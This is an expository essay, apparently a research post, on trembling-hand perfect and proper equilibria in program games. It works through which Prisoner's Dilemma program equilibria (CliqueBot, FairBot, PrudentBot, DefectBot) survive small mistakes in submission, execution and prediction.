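# Trembling-hand perfection and error-robust refinements of program equilibrium

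## Program games and the idea of testing equilibria with small mistakes

In a program game, each player submits a computer program that can read the source code of the other players' programs and then picks an action for the player. A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of this game, meaning that no player could gain by submitting a different program while the others keep theirs. The best-known application is the Prisoner's Dilemma played once, where two self-interested players can cooperate in a program equilibrium but cannot cooperate in equilibrium when they choose their actions directly.

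However, many pairs of programs are equilibria, and some of them are odd. Nash equilibrium also requires each strategy to be a best response only when the other players do exactly what the equilibrium prescribes. The economist Reinhard Selten devised trembling-hand perfection for ordinary games in 1975 to test whether a strategy still makes sense when players occasionally make mistakes. In a program game, somebody might upload the wrong file, a machine might carry out the wrong action, or one program might misread another.

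### The Prisoner's Dilemma between programs

Two players each choose, once, whether to cooperate or to defect. Your payoff depends on both choices:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **You cooperate** | 3 | 0 |
| **You defect** | 4 | 1 |

A player's payoff starts at 1, rises by 3 if the other player cooperates, and falls by 1 if the player cooperates. Each player therefore gets 1 more by defecting, whatever the other does. In the plain game, both defect and get 1 each, although both would prefer the 3 they would get from mutual cooperation.

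Tennenholtz's *Program Equilibrium* (2004) starts from John von Neumann's observation that a computer program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read and compare. Suppose both players submit the program "if the other program is identical to this one, cooperate; otherwise defect", which later writers call CliqueBot. The two files match, so both programs cooperate and each player gets 3. If one player submits any other program instead, the comparison fails, the remaining CliqueBot defects, and the deviating player gets at most 1, so neither player has a reason to switch. This requires no second round for retaliation and no contract, only a machine that runs the programs as written. Oesterheld (2022), in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, credits the construction to McAfee in 1984 and Howard in 1988, with Rubinstein reaching it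 again in 1998.

The same device supports many outcomes besides mutual cooperation. Tennenholtz's general program contains a target strategy for each player and a way for the others to punish that player by holding them to the lowest payoff the others can enforce. If all the files match, the programs play the target, and if one player's file differs, the others punish that player. He used this program to prove a folk theorem, named after similar results for repeated games. It shows that the payoffs of program equilibria are exactly those that the players can reach by independently randomised play and that give each player at least the enforceable minimum. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, that minimum is 1. Mutual defection is therefore an equilibrium outcome, and so is one player always cooperating while the other cooperates half the time, for average payoffs of 1.5 and 3.5. With so many equilibria,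 a further test is useful for narrowing them down.

### Programs that compare, prove and simulate

Six programs recur in what follows. In the rules below, other(X) stands for the action that the other program takes when it faces X.

| Program | Rule |
|---|---|
| CooperateBot | return C |
| DefectBot | return D |
| CliqueBot | if other = my own source code, return C; else D |
| FairBot | if there is a proof that other(FairBot) = C, return C; else D |
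| PrudentBot | if there are proofs that other(PrudentBot) = C and that other(DefectBot) = D, return C; else D |
| Grounded FairBot | with probability ε return C; else run other(Grounded FairBot) and return its answer |

If one copy of CliqueBot has an added comment or is written in another programming language, the two programs defect against each other even though they have the same purpose. It would be better for a program to check what the other does, most naturally by running it. But if each program begins by running the other, neither finishes. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014), following an unpublished draft by Vladimir Slepnev, analyses FairBot, which avoids this regress by searching for a proof about the other program instead of running it.

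When FairBot plays against itself, both copies cooperate. Mutual defection looks just as consistent, since each copy would be right to do whatever the other did, but Löb's theorem, a result in logic, rules it out. By this theorem, if a formal system at least as strong as ordinary arithmetic can prove "if P is provable, then P is true" for some statement P, then it can prove P. Let P be the statement that FairBot cooperates with FairBot. If a proof of P exists, FairBot will find it and cooperate, which makes P true. The formal system can verify this from FairBot's code, so by Löb's theorem it can prove P. Both copies therefore find a proof and cooperate. The outcome is cooperation rather than defection because FairBot searches for a proof of cooperation and defects only if it finds none.

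FairBot as defined in the table is not strictly a program, because no algorithm can decide in general whether a statement has a proof. A practical version searches all proofs up to a fixed length. Barasz and colleagues note that a bounded form of Löb's theorem gives the same result when the length limit is large enough.

Two FairBots form an equilibrium because neither player can gain by switching to another program. If the proof system is sound, FairBot cooperates only with programs that cooperate with it, a property that Barasz and colleagues call being unexploitable. An opponent therefore can't get the 4 that comes from defecting against a cooperator, and can get at most 3, which is what another FairBot gets. But many other programs also get 3 against FairBot, including CooperateBot and PrudentBot, so a player loses nothing by submitting one of them instead. CliqueBot, by contrast, has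 only one best reply, and any other program gets at least 2 less against it.

PrudentBot was designed to fix a weakness of FairBot, which cooperates with CooperateBot and earns 3 when it could defect and earn 4. PrudentBot adds the condition that it must prove the other program defects against DefectBot, which rules out programs that cooperate with everyone. This second proof requires a slightly stronger system, which is arithmetic plus the assumption that arithmetic is consistent. Proving that FairBot defects against DefectBot means proving that FairBot finds no proof that DefectBot cooperates, and FairBot could find one if arithmetic were inconsistent, because an inconsistent system proves every statement. With the stronger system, PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot and defects against CooperateBot.

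Whether one ought to exploit CooperateBot is perhaps a matter of taste. Barasz and colleagues defend exploiting it with the example of a cold virus that "cooperates" by not mutating into something worse. Hardly anyone feels obliged to cooperate in return by infecting friends. The question still comes up, as in AXRP's podcast interview *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (2026), whose topics include how to avoid cooperating with CooperateBot.

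Grounded FairBot, introduced by Oesterheld (2019) in *Robust program equilibrium*, returns to the idea of running the other program. It avoids an infinite regress by cooperating outright with a small probability ε. When two Grounded FairBots meet, each run may start another run inside it, but every run has a chance ε of stopping there, so the chain ends after 1/ε runs on average. The last run cooperates and every run above it copies that answer, so the two programs cooperate with certainty. Oesterheld likens the program to tit for tat, the repeated-game strategy that cooperates first and then copies the opponent's previous move.

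The probability ε must not be too large. Suppose an opponent cooperates with probability q when it faces Grounded FairBot. Grounded FairBot then cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)q, and by the payoff rule the opponent earns

1 + 3[ε + (1 − ε)q] − q = 1 + 3ε + (2 − 3ε)q.

This rises with q as long as ε is below 2/3, and at q = 1 it equals 3. Full cooperation is then a best reply, which agrees with the bound of 2/3 that Oesterheld gives for these payoffs. However, Grounded FairBot cooperates against DefectBot with probability ε and gets nothing in return, so it is exploitable. A PrudentBot that cooperates only with programs certain to defect against DefectBot therefore won't cooperate with Grounded FairBot. For the two to cooperate, Oesterheld has to relax this requirement so that the opponent need only defect against DefectBot with probability at least some threshold no higher than 1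 − ε.

### What "robust" has meant

Several of these papers use the word "robust" in their titles, mostly to describe how programs handle differences in source code rather than mistakes. Barasz and colleagues call cooperation robust when it does not require the two programs to be textually equal. They prove that FairBot, PrudentBot and every other program of the same logical type respond the same way to any two opponents that provably behave alike, and that CliqueBot does not. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) use the word similarly in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*. They call the equilibria behind Tennenholtz's folk theorem "very brittle" and consider programs that run their opponents relatively robust, because these do not distinguish between programs that act the same.

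Oesterheld's 2022 note extends this robustness to programs that differ in method as well as wording. If two players both want a robust cooperative program, but one picks a FairBot and the other a Grounded FairBot, the programs still cooperate. Grounded FairBot either cooperates outright or copies what FairBot does against it, so the formal system can prove that if FairBot cooperates, Grounded FairBot does too. Löb's theorem then completes the argument much as it did for two FairBots.

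So far, robustness has meant that cooperation survives when the opponent's program is also cooperative but is certain to be written differently. Robustness to small mistakes means that your program is still the best one to submit when the opponent will almost certainly follow the equilibrium but has a tiny chance of doing something else, possibly something very different, such as always defecting. A program can be robust in one sense but not the other. CliqueBot, for example, does not cooperate with a copy of itself that contains a stray comment. However, as shown below, a small chance of stray comments gives no player a reason to abandon it.

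### Selten's test

Because Nash equilibrium ignores mistakes, it can allow bad plans even in very simple games. *Sequential irrationality and Nash equilibrium refinements* (Farina, 2021) gives an example taken from Miltersen and Sørensen. A dealer shuffles a pack of 52 cards. Player 1 may end the game at once or offer player 2 $1,000 for guessing correctly whether the top card is the ace of spades. Player 1 can only lose by making the offer and so ends the game. Since player 2 never gets to guess, any plan for guessing is part of a Nash equilibrium, including the plan to say "ace of spades". But if player 1 makes the offer by mistake, that plan earns player 2 less than $20 on average, while guessing that the card is not the ace of spades earns more than $980.

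Selten (1975), in *Reexamination of the perfectness concept for equilibrium points in extensive games*, dealt with such cases by perturbing the game so that each player must play every available strategy with at least some small positive probability. Players know this and choose as well as they can given their own slips and everybody else's. Selten then lets the minimum probabilities shrink to zero. An equilibrium of the original game is perfect if it is the limit of equilibria of perturbed games along some such sequence. An equivalent definition, which is often easier to use, says that an equilibrium is perfect if some sequence of mixed strategies, each giving every pure strategy positive probability, converges to it, and each player's equilibrium strategy is a best reply to every member of the sequence. Van Damme (2002), in *Strategic Equilibrium*, stresses that one suitable sequence is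 enough, so a perfect equilibrium need not withstand all possible trembles.

*Lecture 4* (Weibull, 2015) illustrates the test with a small example outside program games. Each cell lists the row player's payoff first.

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| **A** | 9, 9 | 0, 9 |
| **B** | 9, 0 | 1, 1 |

Both (A, A) and (B, B) are Nash equilibria. At (A, A), a player who switches to B still gets 9 and so gains nothing. But suppose the other player intends A and slips to B with probability δ. Playing A then yields 9(1 − δ), while playing B yields 9(1 − δ) + δ, which is higher for any δ > 0. So (A, A) is not perfect, and the only perfect equilibrium is (B, B), where both players get 1 instead of 9. Selten's test removes an equilibrium that rests on a tie when slips would make deviating better, even if every player prefers that equilibrium.

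The problem with A is that B weakly dominates it, meaning that A is never better than B, whatever the other player does, and is worse in at least one case. In finite two-player games, an equilibrium is perfect exactly when neither player's strategy is weakly dominated by another strategy or by a random mixture of strategies. The calculation above shows why a perfect equilibrium can't include a weakly dominated strategy. If some alternative weakly dominates your strategy, then trembles that give every opposing strategy positive probability will include a case where the alternative does better and none where it does worse.

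The other direction uses a separation theorem from geometry, which implies that any undominated strategy in a two-player game is a best reply to at least one mixture that includes every strategy the opponent could play. If the opponent's slips follow that mixture, your strategy is a best reply to them. It is also a best reply to what the opponent intends, because you started from an equilibrium. Since expected payoffs are averages, it is a best reply to any combination of the two, including one where slips are very rare. The argument fails with three or more players, because the mixture may require the opponents' mistakes to be correlated, whereas Selten's trembles are independent.

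The theorem applies only to finite games, but there are infinitely many programs. To use it, one has to fix a library, a finite list of programs that the players may submit, and the choice of list can affect whether an equilibrium counts as perfect. Weibull gives a case in which adding a strictly dominated strategy, one that nobody would choose on purpose, turns an imperfect equilibrium into a perfect one. This problem led Roger Myerson to a stricter refinement, proper equilibrium, in which mistakes that reduce a player's payoff more must be far rarer than those that reduce it less.

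An equilibrium is strict if every unilateral deviation makes the deviating player worse off. In a finite game, the smallest such loss is greater than zero. Trembles by the other player change expected payoffs by an amount that shrinks with the probability of a tremble, so sufficiently rare trembles cannot make a deviation profitable. A strict equilibrium therefore passes Selten's test under every sequence of vanishing trembles, not just under one chosen to support it.

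Two CliqueBots are in this position, with a wide margin. Suppose the other player intends to submit CliqueBot but submits something else with total probability δ. CliqueBot earns 3 against its copy and, since it defects against everything else, at least 1 otherwise, for an average of at least 3 − 2δ. Any alternative earns at most 1 against CliqueBot and at most 4 against the mistaken submissions, for an average of at most 1 + 3δ. CliqueBot, the most brittle program in the literature, is therefore the better choice whenever δ is below 2/5, or forty per cent. These figures follow from the payoffs above and are not a published result. FairBot has many ties and so has no such margin, and whether it remains a best response depends on which programs are submitted by mistake.

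### Where a mistake can enter

It also matters where the mistakes occur. For games with several moves, Selten's definition applies trembles to single moves, whereas the version above applies them to whole strategies. Van Damme gives a game in which the two definitions disagree. Player 1 can let player 2 choose between payoffs of (1, 2) and (0, 0), or can keep the decision and later choose between (1, 1) and (0, 0). If mistakes affect whole strategies, keeping the decision and choosing (1, 1) guarantees player 1 a payoff of 1 and weakly dominates handing it over. If mistakes affect single moves, player 1 may think they are more likely to slip later than player 2 is, and handing over the decision is then sensible.

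In a program game, a player's strategy is the program they submit. Selten's test, applied to whole strategies, therefore covers only mistakes in choosing the program. Testing for mistakes that occur after submission requires a separate perturbed game.

Suppose one player leaves a stray comment in the file. This is a submission error, meaning that the wrong program enters the game. Both programs read the file with the comment in it, find a mismatch, and defect, so each player gets 1. The other program can react to the mistake because it is in the code. Tennenholtz considered faulty submissions, but only files that break the rules of the language. He assumed a very bad payoff for the player who submits such a file and a very good one for everybody else. This doesn't cover a wrong program that runs normally.

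In an execution error, both files are correct and identical, and both programs return "cooperate", but the machine registers "defect" for one of them. That program's player gets 4 and the other gets 0. Neither file contains any sign of the error, so reading the source code more carefully would not have helped.

A prediction error occurs when one program misjudges the other even though the files and the actions contain no mistakes. Suppose player 1's program receives a copy of player 2's source code with one garbled character, while player 2's program receives a clean copy of player 1's. Player 1's CliqueBot finds a mismatch and defects, player 2's cooperates, and the payoffs are again 4 and 0. This time, a program that compared the code less literally might have ignored the garbled character. A FairBot makes a prediction error if its search stops before it finds the proof it needs, because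 it then defects against a program that was going to cooperate. Barasz and colleagues named the perfectly reliable exchange of source code as the most prominent artificial feature of their set-up.

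## Mistakes in choosing a program: what Selten's test rules out

Selten's test applies to submission errors unchanged once we specify the library of programs a player might submit by mistake, but the result depends heavily on which programs are included. As the library grows from two programs to all possible programs, mutual defection fails the test, then passes, fails again, and finally passes along with every other program equilibrium. The calculations below follow directly from the definitions and payoffs, and most of them seem to be unpublished.

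### From two programs to three

Suppose first that players can submit only FairBot or DefectBot. Two FairBots get 3 each, and every other pairing ends in mutual defection, which gives each player 1. Mutual FairBot and mutual DefectBot are both Nash equilibria. Mutual DefectBot is one because a player facing DefectBot gets 1 with either program. But if the other player intends to submit DefectBot and submits FairBot by mistake with probability b, FairBot earns 1 + 2b while DefectBot still earns 1. FairBot weakly dominates DefectBot in this library, so mutual FairBot is the only perfect equilibrium.

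Unfortunately, this result no longer holds once we add CooperateBot. Each cell below lists the row player's payoff first.

| | FairBot | DefectBot | CooperateBot |
|---|---|---|---|
| **FairBot** | 3, 3 | 1, 1 | 3, 3 |
| **DefectBot** | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 4, 0 |
| **CooperateBot** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 | 3, 3 |

Suppose the other player still intends DefectBot but now submits CooperateBot by mistake with probability a and FairBot with probability b. The three programs earn

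- DefectBot: 1 + 3a
- FairBot: 1 + 2a + 2b
- CooperateBot: 3a + 3b

Compared with FairBot, DefectBot gains 1 when the opponent slips to CooperateBot (probability a) and loses 2 when the opponent slips to FairBot (probability b). When mistakes are rare, DefectBot is therefore a best response if a is at least 2b. Selten's definition requires only one suitable sequence of trembles, and keeping a at twice b while both shrink to zero provides one, so mutual DefectBot is perfect again.

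Mutual FairBot is also perfect, and unlike mutual DefectBot, it doesn't depend on which mistakes are more likely. If the opponent intends FairBot but slips to CooperateBot with probability a and to DefectBot with probability d, then FairBot earns 3 − 2d, CooperateBot earns 3 − 3d and DefectBot earns 1 + 3a. FairBot is best for all small a and d, whatever their ratio. Acar and Meir (2020), in *Distance-based Equilibria in Normal-Form Games*, describe a stricter test from Elon Kohlberg. An equilibrium is truly perfect if, for every sequence of trembles that shrinks to zero, each player's strategy is a best response from some point on. In the three-program library, mutual FairBot is truly perfect and mutual DefectBot is not.

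Selten's own test rules out some equilibria here, though perhaps not the ones we would want it to. If both players randomise between FairBot and CooperateBot, they always cooperate, and this is a Nash equilibrium as long as neither submits CooperateBot more than two thirds of the time. Above that, the other player could switch to DefectBot and earn more than the 3 from mutual cooperation. FairBot weakly dominates CooperateBot, which gets 0 against DefectBot where FairBot gets 1. The test therefore rules out all these mixtures, but it does not rule out mutual defection.

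Adding a program that nobody would choose can have the same effect as adding CooperateBot, which somebody might submit on purpose. Suppose we add to FairBot and DefectBot a program that cooperates with DefectBot and defects against everything else. It earns 1 against FairBot, 0 against DefectBot and 1 against itself. Tossing a coin between FairBot and DefectBot earns 2, 1 and 2.5 against the same three opponents, so the new program is strictly dominated. Yet if the opponent intends DefectBot but slips to the new program with probability a and to FairBot with probability b, DefectBot earns 1 + 3a and FairBot earns 1 + 2b. Mutual DefectBot becomes perfect because we can choose trembles with 3a larger than 2b.

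*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) justifies using a small library of programs on the grounds that adding strictly dominated programs would not change its equilibria. This is true of the Nash equilibria the paper studies, but adding such programs can change the perfect equilibria, as in Weibull's example.

### Adding PrudentBot

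DefectBot passed in the three-program library because it was the only program that took advantage of CooperateBot. PrudentBot also takes advantage of CooperateBot, but it cooperates with FairBot and with itself. The next table gives the row player's payoffs with PrudentBot added to the library.

| | CooperateBot | DefectBot | FairBot | PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **PrudentBot** | 4 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
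| **FairBot** | 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| **DefectBot** | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **CooperateBot** | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |

Against every program in the library, PrudentBot earns at least as much as any other program does. It earns more than FairBot against CooperateBot, more than DefectBot against FairBot and PrudentBot, and more than CooperateBot against everything except FairBot. PrudentBot therefore weakly dominates each of the other programs, and the only perfect equilibrium is the one where both players submit it.

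Mutual FairBot is still a Nash equilibrium, but it now fails the test. If the opponent intends FairBot and slips to CooperateBot with probability a, PrudentBot earns a more than FairBot, and nothing in the library offsets this gain, however small a is. Small mistakes in choosing a program therefore select PrudentBot, the less forgiving of the two cooperative programs, because the best response to an opponent's slip into unconditional cooperation is to exploit it. Barasz and colleagues quote the economist Ken Binmore, who wrote in the 1980s that "rational behavior should include the capacity to exploit bad play by the opponents". Selten's test enforces that requirement whenever the library contains both a program that plays badly and one that can exploit it without giving up cooperation elsewhere.

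That condition matters a great deal in published libraries. Duclaux and colleagues worked out how eight programs act against one another and checked the outcomes with Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs. Their payoffs of 3, 2, 0 and −1 are each 1 less than the payoffs used here, so their results apply here directly. Their library includes CooperateBot, DefectBot and a FairBot with a limited proof search (they call it DupocBot), but not PrudentBot. They find that mutual defection is one of the Nash equilibrium outcomes.

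Their matrix implies that mutual DefectBot also passes Selten's test. To dominate DefectBot, a program or mixture would have to match its 4 against CooperateBot, and only two other programs do, DBot and EBot. DBot gets 0 against DefectBot and EBot gets 0 against a program called TitForTatBot, while DefectBot gets 1 against each. Any mixture of DBot and EBot does worse than DefectBot against at least one of these opponents, so DefectBot is undominated.

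CooperateBot can appear in a perfect equilibrium in this library, although it could not in the four-program library. OBot cooperates with CooperateBot and with none of the other seven programs, so CooperateBot earns 3 against it while no other program earns more than 1. An equilibrium in which both players choose DupocBot or CooperateBot with equal probability passes Selten's test, because the gain when an opponent chooses OBot by mistake can make up for the cases where CooperateBot does worse.

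*The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) comes closest to a published treatment of this question. Players submit strategies written as short documents in ordinary English, and a language model reads both players' documents and applies them. Each player in turn receives a sum and either shares it equally or takes it all. Over the two turns, a player gets 7.55 for taking from somebody who shares, 6.87 when both share, 4.11 when both take and 3.43 for sharing with somebody who takes, so the payoffs are ordered as in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Glass ran nine strategies against each other and found that six were weakly dominated, including Selfish, which always takes. It is still a Nash equilibrium for everybody to submit Selfish, and Glass cites Selten's test as the classical way to exclude this equilibrium.

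Cooperation coalition, the strategy that dominates Selfish, resembles PrudentBot in sharing with conditional cooperators and taking from anyone who shares unconditionally. Mirror, which resembles FairBot, shares with exactly those who would share with it. It is undominated because Glass's nine strategies include Chivalry, which treats each opponent as that opponent would treat an unconditional sharer. Chivalry therefore shares with Mirror and takes from Cooperation coalition, and it is the only opponent in Glass's payoff matrix against which Mirror does better than Cooperation coalition. Without Chivalry, Mirror would be dominated, as FairBot is in the four-program library.

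### When players may submit any program

Since each new program can overturn the previous verdict, a natural solution is to allow every program instead of choosing a library. Selten defined perfection for finite games, and extending it to infinite ones takes some care. *Local Distributed Algorithms for Selfish Agents* (2016), for example, extends a version for approximate equilibria to infinite games. Programs are easier to handle than most infinite sets of strategies because they are finite texts, so we can list them and give each a positive probability. The definition by sequences of trembles then applies unchanged. We also need a rule for programs that never finish running, and the simplest is to count them as defecting.

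Under these rules, every program equilibrium of the Prisoner's Dilemma is perfect. Take any equilibrium in which player 1 submits program p and player 2 submits program q. Let r be the program that cooperates if the other program's text is exactly p and defects otherwise. Suppose player 2 intends to submit q but makes a mistake with total probability δ. Most of these mistakes are r, and the remaining fraction η is spread over all other programs. Player 1's payoffs from p and from any alternative compare as follows, where v is what p earns against q.

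| Player 2 submits | Probability | p earns | Any other program earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| q, as intended | 1 − δ | v | at most v |
| r | δ(1 − η) | at least 3 | at most 1 |
| anything else | δη | at least 0 | at most 4 |

The first row holds because p and q form an equilibrium. In the second row, r cooperates with p, which gives player 1 at least 3, and defects against every other program, which leaves at most 1. The third row assumes the worst, namely that p always gets the lowest payoff in the game and the alternative always gets the highest. Adding up the rows, p earns more than any alternative by at least

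δ[2(1 − η) − 4η] = δ(2 − 6η).

This is positive whenever η, the share of mistakes that fall on programs other than r, is below 1/3. Player 1 then has a reason to stay with p, however small δ is, so we can hold η at 1/4, for example, and let δ shrink to zero. The same construction works for player 2, with player 1's mistakes falling mostly on a program that cooperates only with q. Both players' programs are then best responses all along the sequence, so the equilibrium is perfect.

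For mutual defection, r is the program from earlier that cooperates only with DefectBot. DefectBot never earns less than 1, so the bound is looser, and up to half of the mistakes may fall on programs other than r. The lopsided equilibrium in which one player always cooperates and the other cooperates half the time also passes. With all programs available, Selten's test excludes none of the payoffs that Tennenholtz's folk theorem allows.

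The proof depends on programs being able to recognise each other, which ordinary strategies cannot do. Barasz and colleagues use the same ability to show that no program is best against every opponent. For any program X, they consider an opponent that cooperates with everything except X. Every other program gets at least 3 against this opponent, while X gets at most 1. Glass makes a similar remark about strategies written in English.

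Their conclusion is weaker than the one about perfection. In the three-program library, no program is best against every opponent, yet FairBot weakly dominates CooperateBot. A program can pass Selten's test without being best against every opponent, but not if another program weakly dominates it. The proof above therefore reverses Barasz and colleagues' example by using an opponent that rewards one program instead of punishing it.

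The problem may remain even if programs can respond only to behaviour and cannot compare text. Barasz and colleagues study modal agents, such as FairBot and PrudentBot, whose actions depend only on what they can prove about the opponent's behaviour. They show that if two modal agents act differently towards some modal agent, then there is a modal agent that cooperates with the first and defects against the second. For example, TrollBot cooperates with a program if it can prove that the program cooperates with DefectBot. TrollBot cooperates with CooperateBot and defects against PrudentBot, so PrudentBot no longer dominates CooperateBot once the library includes TrollBot.

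So no modal agent can weakly dominate another that behaves differently. This doesn't quite show that every equilibrium between modal agents is perfect, because perfection requires a single pattern of mistakes that favors the equilibrium program over all alternatives at once. Their result supplies a separate opponent for each alternative.

### Why CliqueBot passes every version

Most equilibria in the unlimited game survive only if players choose certain programs by mistake, but the equilibrium of two CliqueBots survives whichever programs they choose by mistake. This equilibrium is strict. In an infinite game, strictness alone would not be enough, because the losses from different deviations might come arbitrarily close to zero. Here every deviation lowers the deviator's payoff by at least 2, and the earlier bound of 2/5 on the chance of a mistake still applies.

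Acar and Meir call an equilibrium ε-robust if each player's strategy remains a best response whenever each of the other players follows the equilibrium with probability above 1 − ε, whatever they do otherwise. They prove that ε-robustness implies true perfection. Two CliqueBots are ε-robust with ε = 2/5, even when players may submit any program.

In the unlimited game, CliqueBot passes the test of true perfection, and any other program that passes must be just as sensitive to wording. Suppose some alternative p′ earns exactly as much as p against q. If player 2's mistakes nearly always select a program that cooperates only with p′, then p′ earns more than p, however rare the mistakes are, so an equilibrium with such a tie isn't truly perfect.

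But one alternative is always a copy of p with an extra comment, which acts exactly as p does. If q responds to behaviour and ignores wording, it treats the copy just as it treats p, and the two tie. Only a program that punishes a harmless comment can avoid the tie. Barasz and colleagues designed FairBot and PrudentBot to be robust to rewording, so two FairBots fail the stricter test of robustness to every possible mistake, and so do two PrudentBots.

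Selten's test checks whether a player has an incentive to keep submitting a program, and ignores what happens to the players when a mistake occurs. Its treatment of CliqueBot may therefore seem perverse, since CliqueBot stops cooperating when one character differs. Suppose each player's file independently picks up a stray comment with probability 10%, and no two comments are the same. Two CliqueBots cooperate only if both files are clean, which happens 81% of the time, and each player gets 2.62 on average. Two FairBots would cooperate despite the comments and get 3 each. Both players would be better off switching to FairBot together, but a player who switches alone gets 1 against CliqueBot, so each has an incentive to keep submitting CliqueBot. The test also lets the probability of mistakes go to zero, so the loss from stray comments disappears too.

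CliqueBots have a more serious fragility that no small probability can represent. Two CliqueBots cooperate only if the players have already agreed on a file, down to the last character. If two people write a CliqueBot independently, their files will almost certainly differ, and both programs will defect. Barasz and colleagues describe a world of such programs as "akin to an all-out war between incompatible cliques". Selten's test assumes that each player knows what the other intends to submit, so a shared file is part of the equilibrium before any trembling begins. The test does not address whether the players could ever arrive at that file.

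### Are some mistakes too implausible to count?

An obvious objection to the result about all programs is that it relies on absurd mistakes. A player who intends to submit DefectBot might upload an old draft or leave in a test file that always cooperates. It is much harder to see how they would accidentally submit a program that cooperates only with programs whose text exactly matches DefectBot's. If we exclude such mistakes, the proof fails.

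Barasz and colleagues defend PrudentBot with a similar argument. They expect to meet programs that ignore their opponent, such as CooperateBot and DefectBot, and programs that base their actions on predictions of their opponent, such as FairBot and PrudentBot. They do not expect a TrollBot to arise naturally, and they leave open whether this reasoning can be made formal. Their examples of natural programs happen to be the ones in the four-program library, where Selten's test selects PrudentBot.

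Glass goes further and builds the restriction into the method. Players' beliefs about what the others will submit cover only a pool of candidate strategies. A player who gives every candidate some probability will never choose a weakly dominated strategy, for the same reason that perfect equilibria exclude such strategies. Glass accepts that whether a strategy is ruled out then always depends on "the set of plausible strategies", and that a larger pool can reverse the result.

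I think it is right to restrict the mistakes, but a list of permitted programs is a blunt way to do it.

The result in each case depends on how common the different mistakes are relative to one another. Suppose the opponent intends to choose DefectBot, and PrudentBot is available. Slips to CooperateBot make no difference, because PrudentBot and DefectBot both get 4 from them. A slip to FairBot or PrudentBot favors PrudentBot by 2, and a slip to the program that rewards only DefectBot favors DefectBot by 3. Mutual defection therefore fails if slips to the two conditional cooperators are more than one and a half times as common as slips to the program that rewards DefectBot. That seems a safe assumption, and it still allows for slips to the program that rewards DefectBot.

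The choice between FairBot and PrudentBot is less clear. If the opponent intends FairBot, a slip to CooperateBot favors PrudentBot by 1, while a slip to a program that cooperates only with FairBot favors FairBot by 2. FairBot remains the better choice if the second kind of slip is at least half as common as the first. A program that cooperates only with FairBot is easier to produce by accident than one that cooperates only with DefectBot. For example, if a group passes around a FairBot file, a member trying to write a CliqueBot might paste in that file as the text to compare against. The resulting program would cooperate only with that FairBot.

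Selten's definition requires every mistake to be possible but does not specify their relative frequencies. One could specify them by assuming that mistakes are rarer the more they reduce a player's payoff, as Myerson proposed, or by looking at which programs people submit.

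## When costlier mistakes are rarer: proper equilibrium

Myerson (1978), in *Refinements of the Nash equilibrium concept*, kept Selten's small mistakes but required mistakes that lose a player more payoff to be far rarer than those that lose less. Van Damme explains the rule by saying that players try harder to prevent severe mistakes and so make them less often. The rule matters a great deal in program games, where whether an equilibrium passed Selten's test depended on which wrong program a player was most likely to submit.

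To state the rule exactly, suppose that both players submit every program in a finite library with positive probability, and let ε be a small positive number. Their strategies are ε-proper if, for each player and any two programs A and B,

if A earns less than B, then Pr(A) ≤ ε · Pr(B).

A program's payoff here is its average payoff against everything the other player might submit, including mistakes. An equilibrium is proper if some sequence of ε-proper strategies converges to it as ε goes to zero. Myerson proved that every finite game has at least one proper equilibrium and that all proper equilibria are perfect.

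Fudenberg and He (2017), in *Player-Compatible Equilibrium*, point out that the worse of two mistakes becomes infinitely less likely than the other in the limit, however small the difference in payoff. Myerson's rule also compares only mistakes by the same player. Milgrom and Mollner's *Extended Proper Equilibrium* compares mistakes across players too, but in two-player games their refinement coincides with proper equilibrium.

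In the library of FairBot, DefectBot and CooperateBot, mutual DefectBot passed Selten's test because we could choose mistakes that favored it. Suppose both players intend DefectBot. A player who submits FairBot by mistake still gets 1, because both programs defect. A player who submits CooperateBot by mistake gets 0 instead of 1. Under Myerson's rule, the probability a of mistakenly submitting CooperateBot is therefore at most ε times the probability b of mistakenly submitting FairBot.

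Against an opponent who makes these mistakes, FairBot earns 2b − a more than DefectBot. This difference is at least (2 − ε)b, which is positive, so the rule requires each player to submit DefectBot far less often than FairBot. This contradicts our assumption that they nearly always submit DefectBot, so mutual DefectBot is not proper.

The program that cooperates only with DefectBot can't make the equilibrium proper either. It was enough for the equilibrium to pass Selten's test, but a player who submits it against DefectBot gets 0, so submitting it by mistake must also be far rarer than submitting FairBot by mistake.

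### Mutual defection in larger libraries

The same argument works for any finite library that meets two conditions. Every program must be deterministic, so that a given pair of programs always reaches the same outcome. Both players must also be able to submit some program F that is unexploitable and cooperates with itself. FairBot, PrudentBot and CliqueBot all qualify. In such a library, an equilibrium is never proper if each player intends a single program and both programs defect. This result seems to be unpublished, but the proof is short.

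Suppose player 1 intends to submit p and player 2 intends to submit q, and that this pair is an equilibrium. The two programs defect against each other, so each player gets 1. F is unexploitable, so it never cooperates with a defector and earns at least 1 against any program. It cannot earn more than 1 against p or q, because then a player would gain by switching to it. A player who submits F by mistake therefore loses nothing.

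Now compare p with F from player 1's side, for each kind of program that player 2 might submit.

| Player 2 submits | p earns | F earns |
|---|---|---|
| F | 1 | 3 |
| any other program that gets 1 against p | 1 | at least 1 |
| a program that gets 0 against p | 4 | at least 1 |

No program gets more than 1 against p, since player 2 would then switch to it. In the second row, the programs are assumed to be deterministic, so the only possible payoffs are 4, 3, 1 and 0. If a program gets exactly 1 against p, both programs must have defected, so p also gets 1. In the third row, player 2's program cooperates while p defects.

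Only the third row can favor p, and the programs in it cost player 2 more than F does. That ranking still holds when player 1 also makes mistakes, provided they are rare enough. If player 2 submits F with probability b and the third row contains m programs, Myerson's rule limits their total probability to mεb. Player 1's gain from replacing p with F is then at least

2b − 3mεb = b(2 − 3mε),

which is positive once ε is below 2/(3m). So p is not a best response to the very mistakes that are supposed to support it, and the equilibrium is not proper.

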